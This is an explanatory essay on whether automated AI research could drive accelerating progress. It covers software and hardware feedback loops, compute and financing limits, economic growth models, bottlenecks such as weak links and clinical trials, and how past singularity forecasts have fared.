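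Forethought estimates that once AI has taken over AI research, the software loop has about a 50 percent chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself, compared with about 65 percent for the chip technology loop and 80 percent for the chip production loop. These are informed guesses based on qualitative reasons.

Chip production may have the best odds because it depends least on new ideas. Two identical factories make twice as many chips as one. If AI and robots could do all the work and had enough raw materials, factories could build more factories, and output would grow exponentially without any inventions. A steady supply of improvements would then make growth accelerate. Bloom's transistor figures suggest that chip technology also has a good record.

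Hardware gains take longer to arrive than software gains. A company can put a better algorithm on all its existing chips within days, or within months if it has to train a new model. A better chip design only improves new chips, and getting those into service usually takes more than a year. Engineers have to finish and check the design, a factory needs months to make the first batch, and companies then have to install the chips.

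A new chip can spread quickly once it is on sale, as long as purchases keep growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, so more than 60 percent of the capacity at the end of that year was less than a year old.

New factories take longer still. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, started building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024.

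How far each loop could go is much less certain. Davidson and Houlden guessed that software could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient. For chips, Carlsmith's limit from Landauer's principle works out at about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s per watt, while an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt. Chips could therefore become more than eight orders of magnitude more efficient if each operation erased a single bit, but only a little over five if each erased a thousand bits.

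Chip production could eventually run short of electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts AI's present use at tens of gigawatts. Solar panels on 1 percent of the Earth's surface, converting a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, would supply about 180,000 gigawatts on average, or 6,000 times a load of 30 gigawatts.

| Loop | Typical wait for a gain | Rough room for growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Days to months | 6 to 16 powers of ten in efficiency |
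| Chip technology | More than a year | 5 to 8 powers of ten in calculations per watt |
| Chip production | Several years for a new factory | Nearly 4 powers of ten in electricity, with panels on 1 percent of the Earth |

### How revenue buys capability

Hardware also grows because AI makes money. A more capable AI brings in more revenue, which developers spend on more compute to train a still more capable AI. This loop works even if AI does no research. Cunningham and colleagues show that it could in principle accelerate progress without better algorithms, if the extra money bought enough compute or data.

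The loop can run within one company, through its revenue, or across the whole economy, through total output. Cunningham and colleagues think it is obvious that the loop is already running at the company level.

But as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains, each new customer uses compute as well as bringing in revenue, and AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand there will be. If they buy too much, their profit margins shrink, and if they buy too little, customers leave. In April 2026 Anthropic had too little capacity, and its paying customers faced usage limits and outages.

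A company can serve customers without weakening the loop. If it always uses half its compute for customers, its research compute still doubles whenever its total compute doubles. The loop weakens if customers take a growing share of its compute, or if each additional dollar of revenue takes more compute to earn.

Even when more compute brings in revenue to buy still more compute, this loop alone may be too weak to make growth accelerate. Suppose a company's revenue rises by 0.6 percent for each 1 percent increase in its compute. Doubling the compute then raises revenue only about 1.5-fold, so the company needs longer to pay for the next doubling. But the extra compute would also help its researchers find better algorithms, which would bring in more revenue.

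### Several weak loops can make a strong one

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) worked out that technological and economic feedback loops accelerate when together they are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research, even if no single loop is strong enough alone.

An invented example with two sectors, software and hardware, shows how this works. Let *S* be the efficiency of software and *H* the amount of computing power, both starting at 1:

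> pace of software improvement = *S*^0.7 × *H*^0.4
>
> pace of hardware improvement = *H*^0.7 × *S*^0.4

If only software doubles, its pace of improvement rises by a factor of 2^0.7, or 1.62. The next doubling requires twice as much improvement as the last, so it takes 1.23 times as long, and the software loop slows down. The same is true of hardware alone. If both double together, the pace of each rises by a factor of 2^(0.7 + 0.4), or 2.14. The next doubling then takes only 0.93 times as long, so progress accelerates.

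The outcome depends on how much each sector helps the other.

| Effect of each sector on itself | Effect on the other sector | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 1.23 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.93 |

The sectors need not be equally strong. Let *a* be the effect of software on its own improvement and *d* the effect of hardware on its own, both below 1. Let *b* be the effect of hardware on software and *c* the effect of software on hardware. Progress accelerates if

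> *b* × *c* > (1 − *a*) × (1 − *d*)

The left-hand side measures how much the two sectors help each other, and the right-hand side measures how far they fall short of sustaining themselves. In the example, 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 exceeds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If software helped hardware but hardware didn't help software, *b* would be zero and progress could not accelerate, however large *c* was.

With more than two sectors, a matrix shows the effect of each sector on every other sector. Its dominant eigenvalue gives the combined strength of all the loops. Growth accelerates if this eigenvalue is above 1, and in the example it is 1.1.

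A combined strength just above 1 produces a very slow explosion. If the first doubling takes a year, the formula reaches infinity after about 15 years when the strength is 1.1, and after about 73 years when it is 1.02.

### How much automation it would take

Davidson and colleagues give the results of a fuller version of the model in a plain-language article, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Whether growth is explosive in their model depends on labour's share of income, how quickly research returns diminish in each sector, and the share of tasks that AI performs. If AI took over 13 percent of tasks in every sector, that would be enough to make growth explosive. If it took over 8 percent in every sector, the long-run growth rate would double.

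Automating a task in hardware research contributes more to explosive growth than automating one in any other sector, because returns to hardware research have diminished much more slowly. It contributes about ten times as much as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods. In one simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors.

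The 13 percent threshold applies to every sector, including chip factories and construction. AI already leads 26 percent of Anthropic's research, but that is one AI company, and growing automation in a few laboratories doesn't meet the threshold.

The model also leaves out bottlenecks, because it assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. With a lower elasticity, a thousand times as many AI chip designers might add little if human technicians still had to install every machine. Davidson and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to matter, but reply that explosive growth remains possible if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. The threshold is therefore better evidence that several loops can reinforce one another than of when they will do so.

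### Whether the economic loop is strong enough now

Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for AI as a sum of three parts:

> software feedback + feedback through training compute and data + feedback through research compute > 1

In symbols, with the economic loops counted only through compute, this is

> *r* × *e* × *k* + *y* × *k* + *r* × *s* × *y* × *k* > 1

The first term is the product from the condition for software alone, where *r* is the return to research, *e* is the effect of capability on research effort, and *k* is the effect of better algorithms on capability. We can assume that more training compute raises capability as much as better algorithms do. *y* is how much a gain in capability raises the revenue or output that pays for compute, and *s* is the share of research spending that goes on compute.

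Cunningham and colleagues have no estimate of *y*, but we can use their other figures to work out roughly how large it would have to be. Software feedback supplies about 0.6 of the required strength. If *r* is about 1, *k* is 6.5 and compute is two thirds of research spending, the economic loops can supply the remaining 0.4 when *y* is about 0.037. One more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would therefore have to raise revenue or output by about 3.7 percent.

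To reach the threshold, output would have had to grow by almost 80 percent over the 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. The world economy grew by far less than that, but Anthropic's revenue grew by far more. A single company may therefore already be above the threshold while the world economy is well below it.

The company's result holds only while it can buy chips without pushing up their price. A company that doubles its revenue can outbid others for chips that exist or are nearly finished, but if every AI company doubles its revenue at once, they can't all have twice as many chips until manufacturers make more. The calculation also attributes all revenue growth to better AI, although some of it came from people hearing of the product for the first time.

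### How fast the hardware is growing

Researchers often measure the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, these chips need over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses.

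Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the stock of computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated slower growth since 2024, with the computing power added each quarter growing about 2.5-fold a year, or doubling every nine months. It had grown about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s.

This growth is extremely fast, but its rate isn't rising. If AI's help with chip design and production were already making the hardware loops self-sustaining, the rate should be rising. The slowdown since 2023 doesn't rule out some help from AI, because growth might otherwise have slowed even more.

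Epoch AI calculated that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. The index of agent capacity includes memory and the connections between chips, which often limit how fast a model can generate text. Newer hardware can therefore increase the number of automated researchers by more than it increases computing power, though the number of experiments may not grow as much.

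The largest data centres have grown even faster than the total stock. The record rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to 300,000 by June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every seven months. The record for power capacity has doubled only every ten months, so computing power per watt has improved by roughly 40 percent a year.

The largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts in September 2026. If the record capacity kept doubling about every ten months, it would reach 3.8 gigawatts by May 2028, about three quarters of what New York City uses.

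### Memory, power and factories

An AI chip can't work faster than its memory supplies it with data. AI accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes this memory as becoming a binding constraint as models grow. High-bandwidth memory is a type of DRAM. Two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make about 70 percent of the world's DRAM and dominate production of the high-bandwidth kind. If they can't supply enough high-bandwidth memory, a new processor factory won't increase the number of finished accelerators.

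Better designs and higher output from existing factories can still bring large gains quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65 percent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, according to Epoch AI. Because the newer chips were also more powerful, the total computing power shipped doubled. Such jumps are possible when a manufacturer has spare capacity or can switch production from other chips, but they can't continue for long without new factories.

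Data centres are quicker to build than chip factories. Epoch AI finds that the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. Electricity may take longer, since a developer may have to wait for a grid connection, a power line or a gas turbine. Companies can avoid waiting for the grid by generating power on site, but they then need to obtain generators and fuel.

A full-stack explosion would have to speed up all these industries together. Building a data centre faster doesn't help if its chips or power supply arrive late. AI could help with the planning and engineering in each industry, but robots would have to do much more of the physical work before the whole supply chain could grow as fast as software.

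### Who pays for it

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle reported combined capital spending of $226 billion in 2024 and forecast $755 billion for 2026. AI accounts for most of the increase, though some of the spending goes to other things. In June Epoch AI projected that these companies' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or find investors.

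People disagree about whether money is already the main limit. The Information describes capital, not compute, as the primary bottleneck. It cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, and says the total investment needed by 2030 could approach $7 trillion. At Huang's price, $7 trillion would pay for 140 gigawatts.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined Anthropic's data centre plans and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier AI companies, even though their plans cost far more than their current profits.

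Both could be right about different companies. The Information reported on a discussion with executives of Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, smaller companies that rent out AI chips and have to raise money to buy them. Anthropic can have a rich partner such as Amazon build a data centre for it. But if investors lost confidence in AI revenue, even the largest companies would have to cut their plans.

### When spending reaches a large share of the economy

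However willing investors are, spending on AI hardware can't grow much faster than the economy forever. Juniewicz (2026) estimates in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* that AI data centres, chips and networking made up about 0.8 percent of US output in early 2026. The five companies' capital spending has grown by about 83 percent a year since 2024. If AI spending grew at that pace while the economy grew by 5 percent a year, its share of output would reach 10 percent in late 2030 and 100 percent in late 2034. Growth in spending must therefore slow long before 2034.

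Computing power would keep growing even if AI's share of the economy stopped rising, because chips keep improving. The growth rates of new capacity and spending imply that a dollar buys roughly 37 percent more computing power each year. With AI's share constant, computing power could grow about 1.4-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

The usual reply is that AI will make the economy grow faster, so a fixed share of output will buy more chips. This is the economic loop at its largest scale. But even if the economy grew by 20 percent a year, a fixed share of output would let new computing power grow only about 1.6-fold a year. To keep it growing 2.5-fold a year, the economy would have to grow by 83 percent a year.

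Better chips would help more. If AI designers doubled the computing power per dollar every year, total computing power could grow 2.1-fold a year in an economy growing by only 5 percent. This is another reason to consider chip research the most important part of the hardware feedback, although factories still have to make each new design.

### Months and years

A company that automates its research can get more computing power almost at once by reassigning chips that serve customers, though this reduces revenue and can be done only once. It can also buy or rent capacity from others. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, and estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly a ninth of the world total in January 2026, so even getting every AI chip in the world would give OpenAI only about nine times as much computing power.

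Over the following months, the limits would be the supply of finished chips, memory and data centres with working power connections, and the money to pay for them. Over one to three years, companies could introduce new chip designs and complete new data centres. New chip and memory factories usually take longer, and so do many power stations. The size of the economy would become the main limit over several years if spending kept growing at its present pace.

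A software intelligence explosion that lasted four months would therefore have to rely mostly on existing chips, because the world's computing power, growing 2.6-fold a year, would rise by only 38 percent in that time. If the software feedback died out instead, the company would still receive the chips it had already ordered, which could let it train models with algorithms that had been useless on its old machines.

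## From better AI to faster progress in other technologies

AI research could make several years of progress in a few months while hospitals, farms and power stations changed little. That would be an intelligence explosion under some definitions, but a technological singularity in the full sense requires faster progress in technology generally.

### The law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil thinks that technology in general has been advancing faster and faster throughout its history. Kurzweil (2001) gives two reasons in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. People use the tools from one stage of technology to make the next, so each stage arrives sooner. They also invest more in improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Any single method eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil expects another to take over, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes.

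Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. With a steady doubling, the twenty-first century would see roughly 14,800 years of progress at the 2001 rate. His own figure is 20,000, because he thinks the doubling time is also shrinking.

His best evidence comes from computers. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy with each of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The machines used five different technologies, so the trend did not depend on any one of them.

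Kurzweil uses milestones to argue that technology as a whole is accelerating. The first cells took billions of years to evolve, the first stone tools and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, and the World Wide Web spread within a few years. The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked the evolutionary events arbitrarily. Kurzweil's 2005 book plots milestones from 15 separate lists, and these milestones fall close to a single line, so the pattern is not just a result of his own selection.

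But all the lists could share the same bias, because people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. Suppose someone picks milestones from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which looks like acceleration towards the present. A historian with the same habits in 1900 would have found an acceleration towards 1900. The writer Kevin Kelly pointed out in 2006 that a chart like Kurzweil's, which measures time backwards from the present, always puts the singularity at about the date when someone draws the chart.

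The computing figures don't have this problem, but computing may be an exception. Aghion, Jones and Jones note in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that calculation has become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War. Power stations have become only modestly more efficient over the same period, and the laws of thermodynamics leave limited room for further gains.

If technical progress is accelerating as Kurzweil's theory says, income growth should accelerate too. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, he holds that technical improvement is the main source of productivity growth, and productivity growth the main source of income growth. But Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that American income per person has grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics and computers did not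 raise that rate, though growth might have slowed without them. Official statistics miss some improvements in quality, but the missed share would have to grow rapidly to hide a rate of progress that doubles every decade.

### When automation makes growth explode

Economists have also asked what AI would have to automate to break the 2 percent trend. In a paper first circulated in 2017, Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but remains finite on every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite on a definite date. They place Kurzweil's singularity in the first group and Vinge's in the second.

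Full automation of the production of goods is enough for Type I. Machines could then make more machines without any shortage of workers, and if we ignore wear and tear,

> growth rate of output = *g* + *s* × *A*

Here *A* is the level of technology, *g* is its growth rate and *s* is the share of output that people invest. If *g* is 2 percent and *s* × *A* starts at 10 percent, the economy grows by 12 percent a year. After 35 years *A* has doubled, and the economy grows by 22 percent a year.

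If machines do all the research as well, a Type II explosion can follow, unless new ideas become harder to find too quickly. Aghion and colleagues show that even partial automation can be enough if other inputs can replace the remaining human work fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Suppose machines do a share *x* of the tasks in both production and research, and output rises in proportion to technology. Growth then explodes if

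> *x* > (1 − *x*) × (1 − φ)

where φ measures how existing technology affects further research. If φ is 0.5, so that earlier discoveries help, machines must do more than a third of the tasks. If φ is 0, they must do more than half, and if it is −2, more than three quarters. The last value is the one that the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti take from Bloom's work on how ideas get harder to find. Jones has since marked a mistake in the published proof of the general result, which Phil Trammell found and corrected.

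If the elasticity is below 1, however, any essential task that machines can't do, or can't do much better than before, limits total output. Aghion and colleagues imagine an AI that improves itself until its intelligence is infinite. If producing goods also takes physical work, infinite intelligence has only a modest direct effect on output. The AI could still cause an economic explosion by inventing far better ways to do the physical work, if natural laws allow them.

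### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus set the threshold for a singularity at 20 percent growth a year and looked for early signs of one in economic statistics. For him, the key question is how easily information technology can replace other inputs.

Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Failed Singularity Model* describes one of Nordhaus's simulations. Labour is constant, capital becomes 10 percent more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Because information capital can easily replace labour, it takes a growing share of income. When the improving capital receives 20 percent of income, its improvement adds about 2 percentage points to growth, and when it receives 80 percent, about 8. The economy therefore accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

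The model predicts the direction of six economic trends, and Hanson reports that the best estimates contradict four of these predictions. For example, productivity growth should be rising but was slowing, according to the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?*. Capital's share of income should also be heading towards 100 percent. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity would not arrive before 2100.

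Capital's share has risen since then. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) puts it at 33 percent of American private business income in 2000 and 42 percent in 2023. At that pace, it would take almost 150 more years to reach 100 percent.

These tests are useful evidence against the claim that an economic singularity has already begun, but much weaker evidence about the future, because an economy heading for explosive growth can look ordinary for a long time. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth eventually explodes if machines take over every task and falls to a low rate if people always have to do some of them, but the two paths look the same for the first 75 years.

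### Tasks that hold back the rest

Suppose a company needs six months to design a new battery and another six months to build and test it. If AI makes the design work instantaneous, the company can finish a battery in six months, twice as fast as before, but improving the design AI further could not make it any faster. To become four times as fast, the company would also have to halve the time for building and testing.

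Jones calls the slow parts "weak links". Computers now hold a hundred million times as many transistors as they did in the 1970s, but their users are not a hundred million times as productive, since people still have to decide what to calculate. Jones gives radiologists as another example. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them because AI would soon read scans, but reading scans is only part of their job, and there are now more radiologists than before, with higher pay.

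Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if AI did some tasks with infinite productivity and nothing else changed:

> new output ÷ old output = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here *s* is the automated tasks' share of the economy, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They put software at 2 percent of the economy and all cognitive work at a third.

| σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
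|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

With their preferred σ of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work adds only 18 percent to output. Jones's published article has a similar estimate for a larger share of the economy. Even if AI could replace half of all economic inputs, output would rise by only 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

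These numbers are so low partly because they assume that the people who used to do the cognitive work stop working. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, those tasks would have 50 percent more inputs, and output would rise by about 77 percent instead of 18. The battery company also needs this kind of shift to become twice as fast, because it has to use the time it saves on design to build and test the next battery. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the actual increase is probably closer to 18 percent at first and closer to 77 percent later.

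Jones and Tonetti also simulate what happens as machines take over more tasks. In one version, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have across American private business. Economic growth then reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks.

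The paper is preliminary, and these simulations rely on uncertain estimates of past automation. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research estimate which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half the estimated rate, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to these weak links. Economists tend to see them as serious constraints, while many AI researchers expect large effects within decades or even years. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, Bayesian Investor (2026) argues that the elasticity hardly matters once the remaining bottlenecks no longer involve human labour. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match typical workers at general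 physical work by about 2030, and economic growth to reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. If robots arrive that soon, growth will probably be much faster than in Jones and Tonetti's simulations. But the forecast depends on progress in software tasks carrying over to physical ones, for which there is much less evidence.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

An AI that is extremely good at improving algorithms might not do much to improve batteries or treat patients. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which is useful for finding better algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful for producing things in the wider economy. The AI feedback loop needs only narrow capability to keep going.

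Better algorithms usually raise both kinds, but their effect on broad capability could shrink over time. The condition for broad capability to accelerate is

> strength of the AI research loop + change in pass-through > 1

"Pass-through" is the percentage gain in broad capability from a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency. The second term is the percentage by which pass-through changes with each 1 percent gain in efficiency. Suppose the loop has a strength of 1.2, so algorithms improve faster and faster, but pass-through falls by 0.3 percent with each 1 percent gain in efficiency. The sum is 0.9, which is below 1, so the growth of broad capability slows. By the time algorithms are 1,000 times as efficient, their growth rate is four times its starting value, while the growth rate of broad capability has halved.

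Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if larger models and better algorithms were enough to surpass people at optimising algorithms, but other work required data that AI companies didn't have. A company can generate millions of programming exercises with automatic tests, but getting reliable records of how a new drug affects people over ten years requires giving people the drug.

They acknowledge that the real division is less clear-cut. An AI that gets better at tasks with easily checked answers would probably also get better at mathematics and programming in general, which have many uses outside AI research. Progress could then spread to work that is harder to check. A narrow acceleration might therefore come before a broad one, and in between, some products might improve very quickly while others hardly changed.

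### Laboratories, clinical trials and robots

Finding out whether something works can take much longer than designing it. In January 2020, scientists settled the design of Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised its use 11 months later. Even an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only a few days.

But 11 months was extremely fast, since vaccines had usually taken years. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and developers prepared each stage of testing before the previous one had finished. Much of the usual delay was therefore not biologically necessary.

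Larger trials can also shorten some waits. Suppose a vaccine trial needs 200 infections to give a clear answer, and 1 percent of participants catch the disease each year. The trial then needs about 20,000 people for a year, or 40,000 for six months. More participants don't shorten the wait for a side effect that appears only after three years, or for the results of a treatment meant to slow ageing. Researchers sometimes use an early sign of later disease instead, such as a blood measurement, but they first need long studies to confirm that it predicts the disease.

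AI could also help produce more new drugs without shortening any trial, by choosing better candidates. If one in ten drugs that enter human trials succeeds, 100 trials produce 10 drugs. If better predictions raised the success rate to one in two, the same number of trials would produce 50. Each drug would still take as long to reach patients, but medicine as a whole would advance much faster.

Simulation can replace some experiments. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which could otherwise take months or years of laboratory work to determine. It learned from a large public collection of protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades. Few other parts of biology have data of that quality, and whole patients are far harder to simulate than single proteins. Before AI could replace experiments in those fields, it would need data from many more of them.

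Robots could run more of those experiments, day and night, though they can't make cells grow faster. Bayesian Investor thinks that ordinary hardware engineering is now a greater obstacle to useful robots than software, and cites recent systems that handle objects with considerable dexterity. Even if that is right, manufacturers still have to build the robots and show that they are reliable enough for work where mistakes are expensive.

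Cunningham and colleagues add that politics and regulation could slow the use of AI substantially even if the technology is ready. A regulator can use AI to read an application in a day instead of months, but if the law requires a two-year safety study, approval will still take at least two years unless the law changes or the regulator accepts other evidence. Societies may choose to keep some of these delays because the mistakes they prevent are worse than the wait.

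### From more work to more output

Software should be one of the easiest places for AI to speed up a whole industry, since developers need no laboratories and copies cost almost nothing. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent, but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

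The arithmetic of the battery company can explain a gap this large. If coding originally took about 36 percent of the time needed for a release, making it 2.8 times as fast while everything else took as long as before would make releases 1.3 times as frequent. Developers also have to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what goes wrong. This is only an illustration, because the 180 percent increase in coding activity is the upper end of the estimates, and more activity doesn't always mean faster coding. Some of the extra code may also have been less useful, or individual releases may have become larger.

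The gap between releases and downloads has a different cause. AI can increase the supply of software much faster than people can find uses for it. For example, people who already have a good calendar app may not want another.

Statistics for the whole economy look somewhat better. In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) found that American labour productivity outside farming grew by 2 percent a year from 2017 to 2024, 1.2 percentage points faster than from 2012 to 2017. They attribute half of the growth and half of the acceleration to software and software research. MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation*, which announces a talk on this work, presents it as evidence that AI is already visible in productivity statistics.

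That reading is generous, because the figures cover all software and most of the period came before AI wrote much code. Still, one percentage point a year for seven years adds up to about 7 percent, more than three times what Jones and Tonetti expect from unlimited software at an elasticity of 0.5. Their weak-link calculation is limited because it covers only the tasks that software already does, while in practice people keep finding new tasks for it.

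It may be too early to judge the effect of recent AI on the economy. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* warns that lasting effects would probably take years to appear in data on output and productivity. One reason is the "productivity J-curve" described in the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026). Companies first spend time and money training workers and redesigning how they operate, which can lower measured productivity before the gains arrive.

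The J-curve can explain almost any disappointing figure for a while, so it should not count as evidence that large gains are coming. In software, if releases lag behind coding activity only because companies have not reorganised yet, the gap should start to close as companies change how they review and test code. If releases stay far behind even at companies that have reorganised, the remaining human work is probably a more lasting limit.

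## Forecasts of the singularity and how they have fared

People have been putting dates on the singularity, or on the machine that would start it, since 1965, when Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and a forecast of "thirty years from now" can never fail if people keep renewing it.

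### Forecasts made before 2021

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Hardware assumption | Software assumption | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | Probably by 2000 | A highly parallel machine | People first learn more about the brain, about thought, or both | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | The steady growth of computing power continues | A tricky process that ends only after hardware has passed the brain | Open |
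| Moravec, 1998–99 | Cheap computers that match the brain, then robots with human intellect | 2020s, then 2040 | Computing power per dollar keeps growing | Software improves as hardware allows | Hardware arrived by his measure; robots open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Computer passes the Turing test, then the singularity | 2029, then 2045 | $1,000 buys the power of one brain by about 2020 | Brain scans lead to a working model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s | Open |
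| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | Median about 2050 | Budgets and chips keep improving | Training produces the software, with slowly improving algorithms | Open |

Good's forecast failed, but we can't tell whether the cause was hardware or software. In late 2000, the fastest supercomputer performed about 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than most estimates for one human brain. Nobody knew how to program an ultraintelligent machine either, so a faster computer would probably not have made the forecast come true.

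Moravec's hardware forecast did much better. In 1992, most participants at a workshop on thinking machines agreed with his estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer passed his figure for the brain, 10¹⁴ operations per second, in 2005, and by Kurzweil's price data $1,000 now buys about that much computing power. Human-level robots did not appear along with the hardware, though Moravec's date for them is still 14 years away.

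Vinge made two forecasts, and one of them has already failed. He predicted in his abstract that the "technological means to create superhuman intelligence" would exist within thirty years, a period that ended in March 2023. By then the largest supercomputers far exceeded most estimates of the brain's computing power, so the missing part was the software. His other forecast, which has a wider window, runs until 2030. He also described how his forecasts could fail. If single neurons compute far more than most people believed, he wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up". Total computing power has instead kept growing.

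Kurzweil's reasoning has done worse than his dates. By his own price data, computing power per dollar is still more than six doublings short of what he had expected by 2020. Developers also created the software by training neural networks on text, not from brain scans as he had expected. Yet his 2029 date for the Turing test may turn out to be too late. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, participants chatted for five minutes with both a person and a language model, and they picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil's 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires two-hour interviews, which is a much harder test.

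Cotra got the hardware roughly right and underestimated algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, she later moved her date to about 2040. The same article describes a model by Tom Davidson that adds AI's help with AI research to her method. It predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and at most another year to become significantly superhuman. Because the forecast counts from the 20 percent mark, nobody can score it until people agree that AI has passed that mark.

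Nordhaus's opposite forecast of 2015, that no economic singularity would arrive before 2100, is also still standing.

### How the recent forecasts came about

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, of 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events. METR asked them how likely it was that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would progress as much as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. It measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Doubling both the training compute and the efficiency of the algorithms therefore quadruples effective compute.

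The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster 8 percent. METR then asked them to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent and the experts' to 20.5 percent. METR acknowledges that eighteen people are too few for the exact percentages to mean much, but the comparison shows that this kind of evidence would bring the two groups closer together.

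The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a much larger panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its April and May 2026 survey on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

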